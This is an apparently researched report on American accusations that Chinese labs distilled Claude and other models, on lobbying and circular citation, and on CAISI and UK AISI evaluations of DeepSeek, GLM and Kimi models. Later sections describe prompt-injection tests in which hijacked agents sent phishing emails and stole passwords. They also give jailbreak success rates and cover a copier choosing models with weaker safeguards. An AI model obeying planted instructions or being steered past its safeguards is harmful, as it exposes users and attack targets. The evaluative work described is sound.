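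The September report also offers a partial explanation for GLM-5.3's hacking ability. According to Anthropic, Zhipu set hacking exercises for another American company's best model before the launch and collected the solutions. Anthropic says Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the other company's model and to Claude Opus 4.6, whose safeguards it considered weaker. This account makes Anthropic's newest model look better than an unnamed competitor's, and outsiders can't confirm it. Still, it is plausible that good safeguards on the original model could limit what a copier gets, and Anthropic did admit that one of its own older models was an easier target.

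### Does copying strengthen the case for chip controls?

Anthropic's second conclusion was about export controls, which it has long supported. It argued that people wrongly took China's rapid progress as proof that the controls had failed, when that progress depended "in significant part" on abilities copied from American models. It added that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so the controls also limit copying. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, had already linked the two issues the day after OpenAI's memo. Its *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) described distillation as a way for China to get around the controls.

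The argument was weakest for DeepSeek, the company whose success had raised the most doubt about the controls, because in February Anthropic could attribute only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. The September figure strengthens the argument for DeepSeek's newer models, but not for R1.

Anthropic's point about chips is half right. American companies' chips produce the answers, but the copier needs its own chips to train on them. Lambert explained that large-scale reinforcement learning requires the student model to produce its own attempts, which use most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. A shortage of chips would therefore still hold a copier back.

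On the other hand, Lambert called distillation "a shortcut to more compute". A developer without enough chips can in effect rent American ones by paying for Claude's answers, and he thought getting forbidden accounts was much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Supporters of the chip controls can reasonably respond by trying to block this way around them, while opponents can argue that the controls achieve less than promised. Lambert thought restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to stop distillation, which he considered almost impossible to prevent entirely.

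### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

Lambert made the best-known estimate, using Anthropic's February figures. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax together had about 16.4 million exchanges, which gives

16.4 million × 10,000 ≈ 164 billion tokens, and
16.4 million × 25,000 ≈ 410 billion tokens.

He rounded this to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. For comparison, Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on, used a set of 20 billion tokens for one stage of its training, and he thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable. The copied data could therefore have meaningfully improved the Chinese models. DeepSeek's share was so small that he expected a "negligible" effect. He did not consider distillation a crucial factor, partly because adding another model's answers to the training data sometimes makes the model being trained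 worse. Working out which answers help is itself a research problem.

The September figures make that judgment look outdated. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly 75 to 190 times the Olmo 3 set. The real number could be much lower if the exchanges were shorter, and Alibaba also used Claude for other research. Sokhansanj's July argument also looks outdated, because he used DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to suggest that the company had distilled no more than everyone else.

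The US agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. But scale shows only how much the companies expected to gain. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers kept up. She said that Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative" and that distillation can't reproduce a whole model. She also described other ways American secrets can leak, including hacking and employees who change jobs.

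The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much copying has helped Chinese companies. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* accompanies an October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, and uses an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. By SCSP's approximate reading, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. SCSP cautioned that "convergence does not establish causation". The lead also grew during a year when, according to the US agencies, several Chinese companies were copying on a large scale. That is some evidence against the view that copying explains nearly all Chinese progress, although the lead might have grown more without it.

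Researchers could learn more from a controlled experiment, training the same model with and without copied answers and comparing the results. Anthropic said its own research had found significant gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. This suggests copying matters a good deal, but Anthropic didn't say in its report how large the gains were.

### What the government did

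Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. In an April 23 memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing.

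Kratsios was more careful than some of the people who repeated his accusation. He wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times, though they could do about as well on selected tests for much less money. He also repeated Anthropic's safety argument in a stronger form. Anthropic had said that copied models were unlikely to keep their safeguards, while Kratsios wrote that copying let foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols", ASIS International reported.

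The memo named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts that the next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. Kratsios's phrase "industrial-scale campaigns" was also in the first sentence of Anthropic's post. This is good evidence that Anthropic influenced how officials presented the issue, but it doesn't prove that they relied on Anthropic for the facts, because the government said it had information of its own.

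Kratsios promised to share information with AI companies and to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. He announced no sanctions, according to The Next Web. Huizenga's bill, as the committee approved it, would go further by giving the government 180 days to identify the companies behind such campaigns and the networks that supply their fake accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers, and officials would vote on whether to add them to the export-control Entity List. The president could also freeze their American property. The bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate.

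Just Security supported the bill partly because a government assessment would replace a debate "based on corporate disclosures by the targeted labs". It acknowledged that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer. Industry groups worried about the costs for American cloud companies, which would have to check whether their customers were connected to a listed company.

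In June, Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Axios reported that the Commerce Department also put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month, and that Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. After months of telling officials that its models were a national asset that needed protection, Anthropic was under stricter controls than the companies it accused of copying them.

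In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable. He also defended legitimate distillation as a "vital" part of open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Axios observed that this distinction could let the government punish Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general. The US agencies repeated the charge in September, writing that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. In its own report that month, Anthropic said that most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus models, and it described only Zhipu as targeting Fable. The government may have had other evidence.

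The agencies mostly gave American companies advice. They recommended watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, sharing intelligence with one another, and "subtly" altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful. Legitimate customers wrongly suspected of copying, such as researchers, could then get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic had already begun summarizing Claude's reasoning and asking suspicious users to prove their identity. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that AI companies shared little information about distillation because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

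By December 2026 the US government had made the accusation part of its official policy, but neither the Kratsios memo nor the September advisory penalized any of the accused companies.

### Timing, copyright and the Chinese response

Critics have pointed to the timing of these accusations. Anthropic's February post, published while policymakers in Washington were debating chip sales to China, included a section on export controls. According to Sokhansanj, the company published a policy paper in May, during Trump's trip to China, that highlighted distillation. Anthropic evidently wanted to influence those debates. But by February OpenAI had been complaining about DeepSeek for a year, and Anthropic said it had caught MiniMax in the middle of its campaign, so it also had an ordinary reason to publish then. The timing is evidence about Anthropic's aims, but it doesn't affect whether the company's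 counts are accurate.

The charge of hypocrisy is harder to dismiss. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and Fortune mentioned that settlement alongside the company's complaint about copying. Anthropic's past conduct doesn't make its accusations false, but it weakens any claim that learning from someone else's work without permission is always wrong. The judge in the authors' case had ruled that training on legally purchased books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not. Sokhansanj drew a similar line for distillation, treating the fake accounts as the clearest wrong and the learning as much harder to condemn. He warned that AI companies that had learned from everyone else should not get broad new rights to stop others from learning from them.

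The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Its researchers had answered OpenAI's original accusation in 2025, during the review of their *Nature* paper. They told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although its web training data would have included some AI-written text. That answer doesn't cover the later accusations about Claude.

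Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on Anthropic's June letter for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper, and the article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. He said that distillation was common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to hold China back. Distillation is common, as Anthropic had also said, but Tian's answer did not address the fake accounts. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime as well.

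## By what other routes do companies' claims about rivals reach lawmakers?

AI companies also make claims about rivals directly to the government. They answer requests for comment, write to committees, testify at hearings and brief officials in private. These claims are harder for outsiders to check than published tests, and some never become public.

### How experts think companies influence policy

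For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024: one current and one former congressional staffer, five researchers, six people from American think tanks and other nonprofits, and four from similar groups in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence, could add others, and said which mattered most in AI policy. The table shows the six channels that came up most often.

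| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
| Status | officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
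| Media capture | sponsored content and close ties with journalists | 7 |

A company can use a safety publication about a rival to set the agenda and manage information at the same time, because it picks both the subject and the data. The former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military about its own statistics: "it feels like you're just losing."

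The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any law. The sample was small and not random, the study covered only harmful influence on American policy, and the interviews took place a year before DeepSeek released R1. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak rules than about rules designed to keep competitors out, which only three of them discussed. One of the three doubted that companies wanted such rules, giving the now outdated reason that they had not yet made AI a commercial success.

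Another study used news articles about major international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Reporters mostly see the public side of lobbying, so the study probably misses many private letters and meetings.

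### Amodei on DeepSeek

Dario Amodei responded to R1 within days in his essay *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on January 29, 2025. He called many claims about the threat to American AI leadership "greatly overstated". He estimated that DeepSeek had come close to matching American models that were seven to ten months older, at a lower cost. NBC DFW reported that he did not see DeepSeek's people "themselves as adversaries". But he thought R1 made export controls "even more existentially important".

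On the same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. R1 could not settle the argument because nobody knew what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1 came out, so its release was a new occasion to argue for something he already believed.

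In a February 5 interview with Schneider (2025) in *ChinaTalk*, he discussed a more specific danger, that DeepSeek would generate information about biological weapons. This claim came from Anthropic's own testing and reached Congress that summer.

### OpenAI's letter to the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many universities, think tanks and business groups replied, according to Just Security. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reported that both companies used their replies to warn about DeepSeek's R1.

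In OpenAI's reply, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force it to manipulate its models to cause harm. He also wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly" explained how to commit crimes such as identity fraud, and linked to a test by the technology company Cisco.

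The Cisco link gave officials some outside evidence to check. Lehane gave no source for "state-controlled", and the House committee that investigated DeepSeek a month later did not call the company that. It concluded from Chinese corporate records that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, effectively controlled the company, though it also described significant ties to the state. Lehane went even further beyond the evidence when he presented the models' weak refusals as a reflection of the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property, since too little safety training would explain them more simply.

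OpenAI's Lehane suggested that security rules for data centers in friendly countries could include a ban on Chinese equipment and on models that violate privacy and create security risks. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) accused OpenAI of urging the government to ban its Chinese competitor. The proposal was narrower than that, but DeepSeek would still have lost customers in many of the world's richest markets.

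Lehane also used competition with China to argue for less regulation of OpenAI. He wanted the federal government to override state laws on advanced AI and to protect companies' ability to train on copyrighted material, and he warned that China would otherwise gain an advantage. Wei and colleagues heard similar accounts of companies invoking an "AI arms race" to resist regulation.

The letter's first page allowed the government to reuse its contents "without attribution", wording the White House had asked respondents to include. A government plan could therefore include a company's sentence without naming the company.

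At least one of OpenAI's ideas resembles later policy. Lehane suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute and having the government test foreign models for back doors and malign influence. By September the institute had become CAISI, with a mandate to test models from foreign adversaries. This doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change, since officials had many other submissions and their own reasons for worrying about China. Even if OpenAI did cause it, this would be a poor example of regulatory capture, because a government laboratory that can check companies' claims is useful to the public.

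### The House report on DeepSeek

On April 16, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP, chaired by John Moolenaar, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted Nvidia chips. It relied on AI companies mainly for the copying accusation, and its sourcing varied.

The committee identified its source most clearly when it drew on OpenAI. It quoted a long passage from a letter in which OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning from its models and used those models to grade and filter training data. Readers could see that the accusation came from OpenAI, but they could not check the letter, which the committee listed only as a document "on file".

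Other claims were harder to trace. The committee wrote that "U.S. industry leaders" had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had copied their models, but it named only OpenAI. The committee also stated as fact, without citing a source, that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts.

The report's summary opens with a quotation from an unnamed "U.S. AI Executive", who put America's lead at "closer to three months" than 18. Amodei had estimated seven to ten months in January, and Anthropic later told Congress that R1 had temporarily cut the lead to six. The committee led with the shortest of these estimates, though they may measure different things. Because the executive was anonymous, readers could not check whether the executive's company wanted tighter export controls.

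The committee also contrasted DeepSeek with American companies that "impose safeguards to limit genuinely harmful content". It cited web pages where Google and OpenAI describe their own safety tools, which show that the tools exist but not how well they work. Alarming claims about rivals evidently don't always get into official documents, since the committee left out Anthropic's biological-weapons test even though Amodei had been discussing the subject in public for two months.

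Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*, citing Bloomberg, described the panel's report as influenced by OpenAI. That is fair for the section on copying, but for the rest the committee relied mostly on security firms, corporate records, chip analysts and news stories. Its leaders had already raised chip smuggling through Singapore in January. The report recommended keeping Chinese models off government devices, restricting more Nvidia chips and controlling remote access to chips abroad, among other measures. Anthropic asked for similar chip restrictions in later documents, but that similarity doesn't establish whether the company influenced the committee or the committee influenced the company.

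### How "highly likely" became a fact

The accusation of copying became more certain as people repeated it.

| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2025 | House Select Committee on the CCP, report | "highly likely" that DeepSeek used "unlawful" distillation |
| April 16, 2025 | The committee's press release | "trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models" |
| February 2026 | Moolenaar, in a statement | Chinese companies "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek" |

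The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), omits the committee's qualifier "highly likely". The Democratic members' version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), opens in almost the same words but keeps "likely". The Taipei Times reported that Moolenaar made the last statement after OpenAI sent the committee its February 2026 memo.

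The word "unlawful" also went beyond the evidence. In the body of the report, the committee found that DeepSeek had violated American companies' terms of service, which isn't necessarily against the law.

Politicians also exaggerate claims about AI developers without an AI company's help. The committee's report says, citing a test by the security company Promptfoo, that DeepSeek changes or suppresses 85% of its answers on topics the CCP considers sensitive. The press release dropped the limit to sensitive topics and said "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", which implies that the model censors most of its answers overall.

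### Anthropic's answers to Congress

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified to the same committee on June 25, 2025. Members then sent him written questions, and the company submitted its answers on September 10. In those answers, *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) wrote that most American models include guardrails, "while Chinese models like DeepSeek often lack basic safeguards". The only Chinese models he gave test results for were DeepSeek's, so the results can't support a claim about Chinese models in general.

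Anthropic tested R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1, with 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated "concerning". R1-0528 refused four of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

The difference is probably real. If R1-0528 and the stricter Claude model were equally likely to refuse, and the answers were independent, a gap as wide as four refusals against 13 would occur in only about 1.5% of such tests. But the Claude models also failed to refuse about half the questions. Representative Haley Stevens had written in her question to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests", and Clark didn't point out that his figures contradicted this.

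A count of refusals also doesn't measure whether the answers would help anyone. Clark acknowledged that the R1 models had no abilities that would create "materially new national security risks". They would discuss biological weapons but apparently couldn't make an attacker much more dangerous. In the same document, he also warned that models like R1-0528 could improve attackers' work. Both statements can be true if the improvement is small, but someone who quoted only the second would make the danger sound greater than Anthropic had found.

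Clark also complained that DeepSeek had not disclosed what safety testing it did before release, if any. Later that month, DeepSeek's *Nature* paper included a safety evaluation of R1.

Clark asked Congress to tighten chip controls, make CAISI permanent and strengthen its testing of foreign models. He admitted that Anthropic's national security expertise was "limited relative to the federal government", which is a good reason to have officials repeat its tests. The same document promoted Anthropic's products, so the company was answering members' questions about DeepSeek's safety while also trying to sell to the government. Clark proposed giving every federal employee an AI assistant, called for faster approval of new models, and mentioned that all 18 American intelligence agencies used Claude Gov, the company's version for government.

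### Three figures in Anthropic's 2026 essay

On May 14, 2026, Anthropic published an essay describing two possible futures for American and Chinese AI. In the first, the United States closes gaps in its chip controls and curbs distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese companies nearly catch up. The essay coincided with President Trump's trip to China and with debates in Congress over chip licenses and access to cloud computing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

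Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contains three figures that readers could easily misuse. The first is the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States might "lock in" by 2028 if it adopts the right policies. For May 2026, the company estimated only that American models were "at least several months" ahead, and it called such estimates uncertain. It cited outside estimates of China's shortage of computing power to support its general argument, but did not explain how it derived the 12 to 24 months from them. The Decoder correctly presented the figure as part of the favorable scenario.

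The second figure is that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic dated this "as of last year", meaning 2025, and named no source in its text. The Decoder wrote that only three had published evaluations "so far", which made an old count sound current. Anthropic gave no matching count for American developers, although its argument depends on that comparison. A company can also test a model without publishing the results, so the figure is a better measure of openness than of safety.

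The third has the clearest source. Anthropic credited CAISI with finding that R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI published this finding on September 30, 2025, about three weeks after Clark's answers. The model was a year old when Anthropic published its essay, which gives the model's version number but not the date of the test. As evidence that the problem had continued, Anthropic cited an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous requests far less often than leading American models. It did not name the assessor or give any numbers in the text.

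All three figures are part of an argument about chips. Anthropic reasoned that a bigger American lead would make AI safer, because when Chinese developers are close behind, companies on both sides rush releases and governments hesitate to regulate. Weak safety testing in China is a reason to worry about Chinese models, but it doesn't show whether American companies would be more careful with a two-year lead, which is the more doubtful part of the argument.

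ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compared Anthropic's policy papers to religious dogma and accused the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The accusation is too harsh in one respect, because Anthropic did address two common objections, that chip controls push China to make its own chips and that shortages encourage innovation.

But Anthropic was selective about which Chinese sources to believe. It accepted executives' statements that chip shortages were holding them back, but suggested that officials who called the controls futile were "likely angling to influence US policymakers". It could have been just as suspicious of the executives, since complaining about a shortage may help them get more chips.

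### Circular citation

Circular citation occurs when people repeat one piece of evidence until it appears to come from several sources. For example, a company might cite a government test, and a legislator might then cite the company. A reader who sees both the test and the legislator's statement may think two sources have confirmed the claim, when both rely on the same test.

Counting a repeated report as independent evidence can make a reader much too confident in a claim. Suppose a reader at first thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that a report supporting it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true. One such report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second such report, if independent, raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds should stay at 3 to 1.

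The clearest case in the DeepSeek documents involved a think tank. Exactly a year after *DeepSeek Unmasked*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified before the committee that had written it. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), he quoted the committee's own finding that DeepSeek had very likely copied OpenAI's models and added that "independent reporting" had corroborated it.

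Mahmood's footnote lists two news stories, both from January 29, 2025, eleven weeks before the committee's report. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had used its models. *Fortune* reported that the White House's AI adviser said DeepSeek had done so. The *Journal* story described OpenAI's suspicion, and the committee later relied partly on OpenAI's letter about the same suspicion, so the story can't independently confirm the committee's finding. The adviser may have had other information, but Mahmood didn't show that the adviser had any.

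Real corroboration might also have exposed a disagreement about the number of accounts. The committee had written that DeepSeek bought dozens, but Mahmood told it that DeepSeek had probably used "a few". His one piece of evidence that didn't depend on OpenAI's records was that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. That is consistent with copying, but also with DeepSeek's explanation that its web data included AI-written text.

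Stevens's question to Clark was a milder case. Anthropic described its test to Congress, Stevens used the result as the premise of a question, and Clark answered by citing Anthropic's tests again. A later reader could quote a member of Congress as saying that Claude reliably refuses, though the claim came from Anthropic. But Stevens attributed the test to the company, so anyone who read her whole question would know its source.

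The documents show Anthropic citing the 94% figure as a government test result and naming CAISI as the agency, but none shows a legislator citing Anthropic for that number as if it were separate evidence. Anthropic lobbied for CAISI, but CAISI ran its own test, so the result would be circular only if the agency had relied on Anthropic's data.

The accusation against DeepSeek could be true even if some of its supposed confirmation is circular. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA supports it better than Mahmood's news stories do, because the agencies did not have to rely on OpenAI.

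## Do independent testers confirm what the companies say?

CAISI and UK AISI don't sell models, and they have tested several of the Chinese models that American companies warn about. Their results broadly support the companies' claims about how capable the models are, but only partly support their claims about how weak the safeguards are. The results provide little evidence about whether Chinese developers are careless.

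### The DeepSeek evaluation

The 94% jailbreak figure that Anthropic cited in its 2026 essay comes from an evaluation CAISI published on September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

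CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The announcement gave neither the rates nor error margins, so "12 times" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

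Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He had a stake in the argument too, since he makes open models that have had their refusals removed.

Hartford correctly stressed that CAISI had found no back doors or spying and that a downloaded model sends nothing to China, but CAISI hadn't claimed otherwise in its announcement. He also complained that outsiders couldn't reproduce the private benchmarks. His best objection was that CAISI had left out open models from Meta and Mistral, so readers might blame China for a weakness that open models share. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but it announced only a single jailbreak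 figure for the American models, 8%, so readers can't tell how gpt-oss did.

CAISI's finding on cost quickly went out of date. In 2025 it found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The next spring, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

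### How far behind are the Chinese models?

To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit the results and puts them on a scale where 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten.

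DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, with 95% confidence. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the true multiple is probably between 11 and 18.

CAISI then compared V4 Pro with American models and found that it most resembled GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with models only about two months old. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list before it saw the results and included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

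Z.ai also rated its own model generously, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The table shows scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in percent, with standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
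| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

GLM-5.2 leads Opus 4.8 by half a point on science questions, which is well within the margin of error. On PortBench it trails by 19 points. The standard error of that difference is √(4.5² + 4.0²) ≈ 6.0 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

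PortBench, one of the private tests Hartford disliked, shows why CAISI wants them. GLM-5.2 was only about four points behind the older Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI had measured Opus at 79%, but it was 18 points behind on PortBench. Developers can prepare for a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, but not for one they have never seen. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust CAISI about what PortBench contains.

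CAISI's margins of error account for chance but not for differences in how testers set up a benchmark. The joint report on Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI released six days later lists GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24.4%. That is three percentage points higher than in the table, a difference more than three times the stated error.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap for hacking alone. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute also ran each model ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 only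 matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

UK AISI's estimate of "4 to 7 months" combines these results from different tests and models, so the range isn't an error margin. The institute considered the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly by not tuning its setup for them. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

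A gap in months can also mislead when progress is uneven. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks because it matched a model from February 2026. But Mythos Preview, released in April, was a much larger jump in ability, and by CAISI's figures it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. UK AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Uneven progress may also help explain why the two governments seemed to disagree about the trend. UK AISI saw the gap in hacking narrowing, while Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, described CAISI's chart for five subjects as showing a widening gap.

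UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before its weights were public. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gave Kimi K3's ExploitBench score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the best American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Zero out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, which is still far below the American models' average.

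In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. That one success shows the model can complete the attack, but the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

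These measurements support most of the American companies' claims about capability. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had nearly matched models seven to ten months older. That is close to UK AISI's figure of six to ten months for that year, although UK AISI tested only hacking. An unnamed American executive's estimate to the House committee, "closer to three months", looks too short. Outside figures also give some support to Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai's method of combining revisions may have raised its model's score. DeepSeek and Z.ai made the clearest exaggerations, about their own products.

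### How weak are the safeguards?

CAISI's results support Anthropic's and OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek, but its results for GLM-5.2 were more favorable. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

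CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks with no obviously malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* cited CAISI's reports as evidence that Chinese safeguards are "consistently weak" and called for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". That generalization is too broad for GLM-5.2, whose overall performance CAISI called "mixed".

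CAISI's result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. Anthropic tested a newer model and may have used better attacks, so both results could be right. Running the same attacks on both versions would show whether the difference comes from the models or the attacks.

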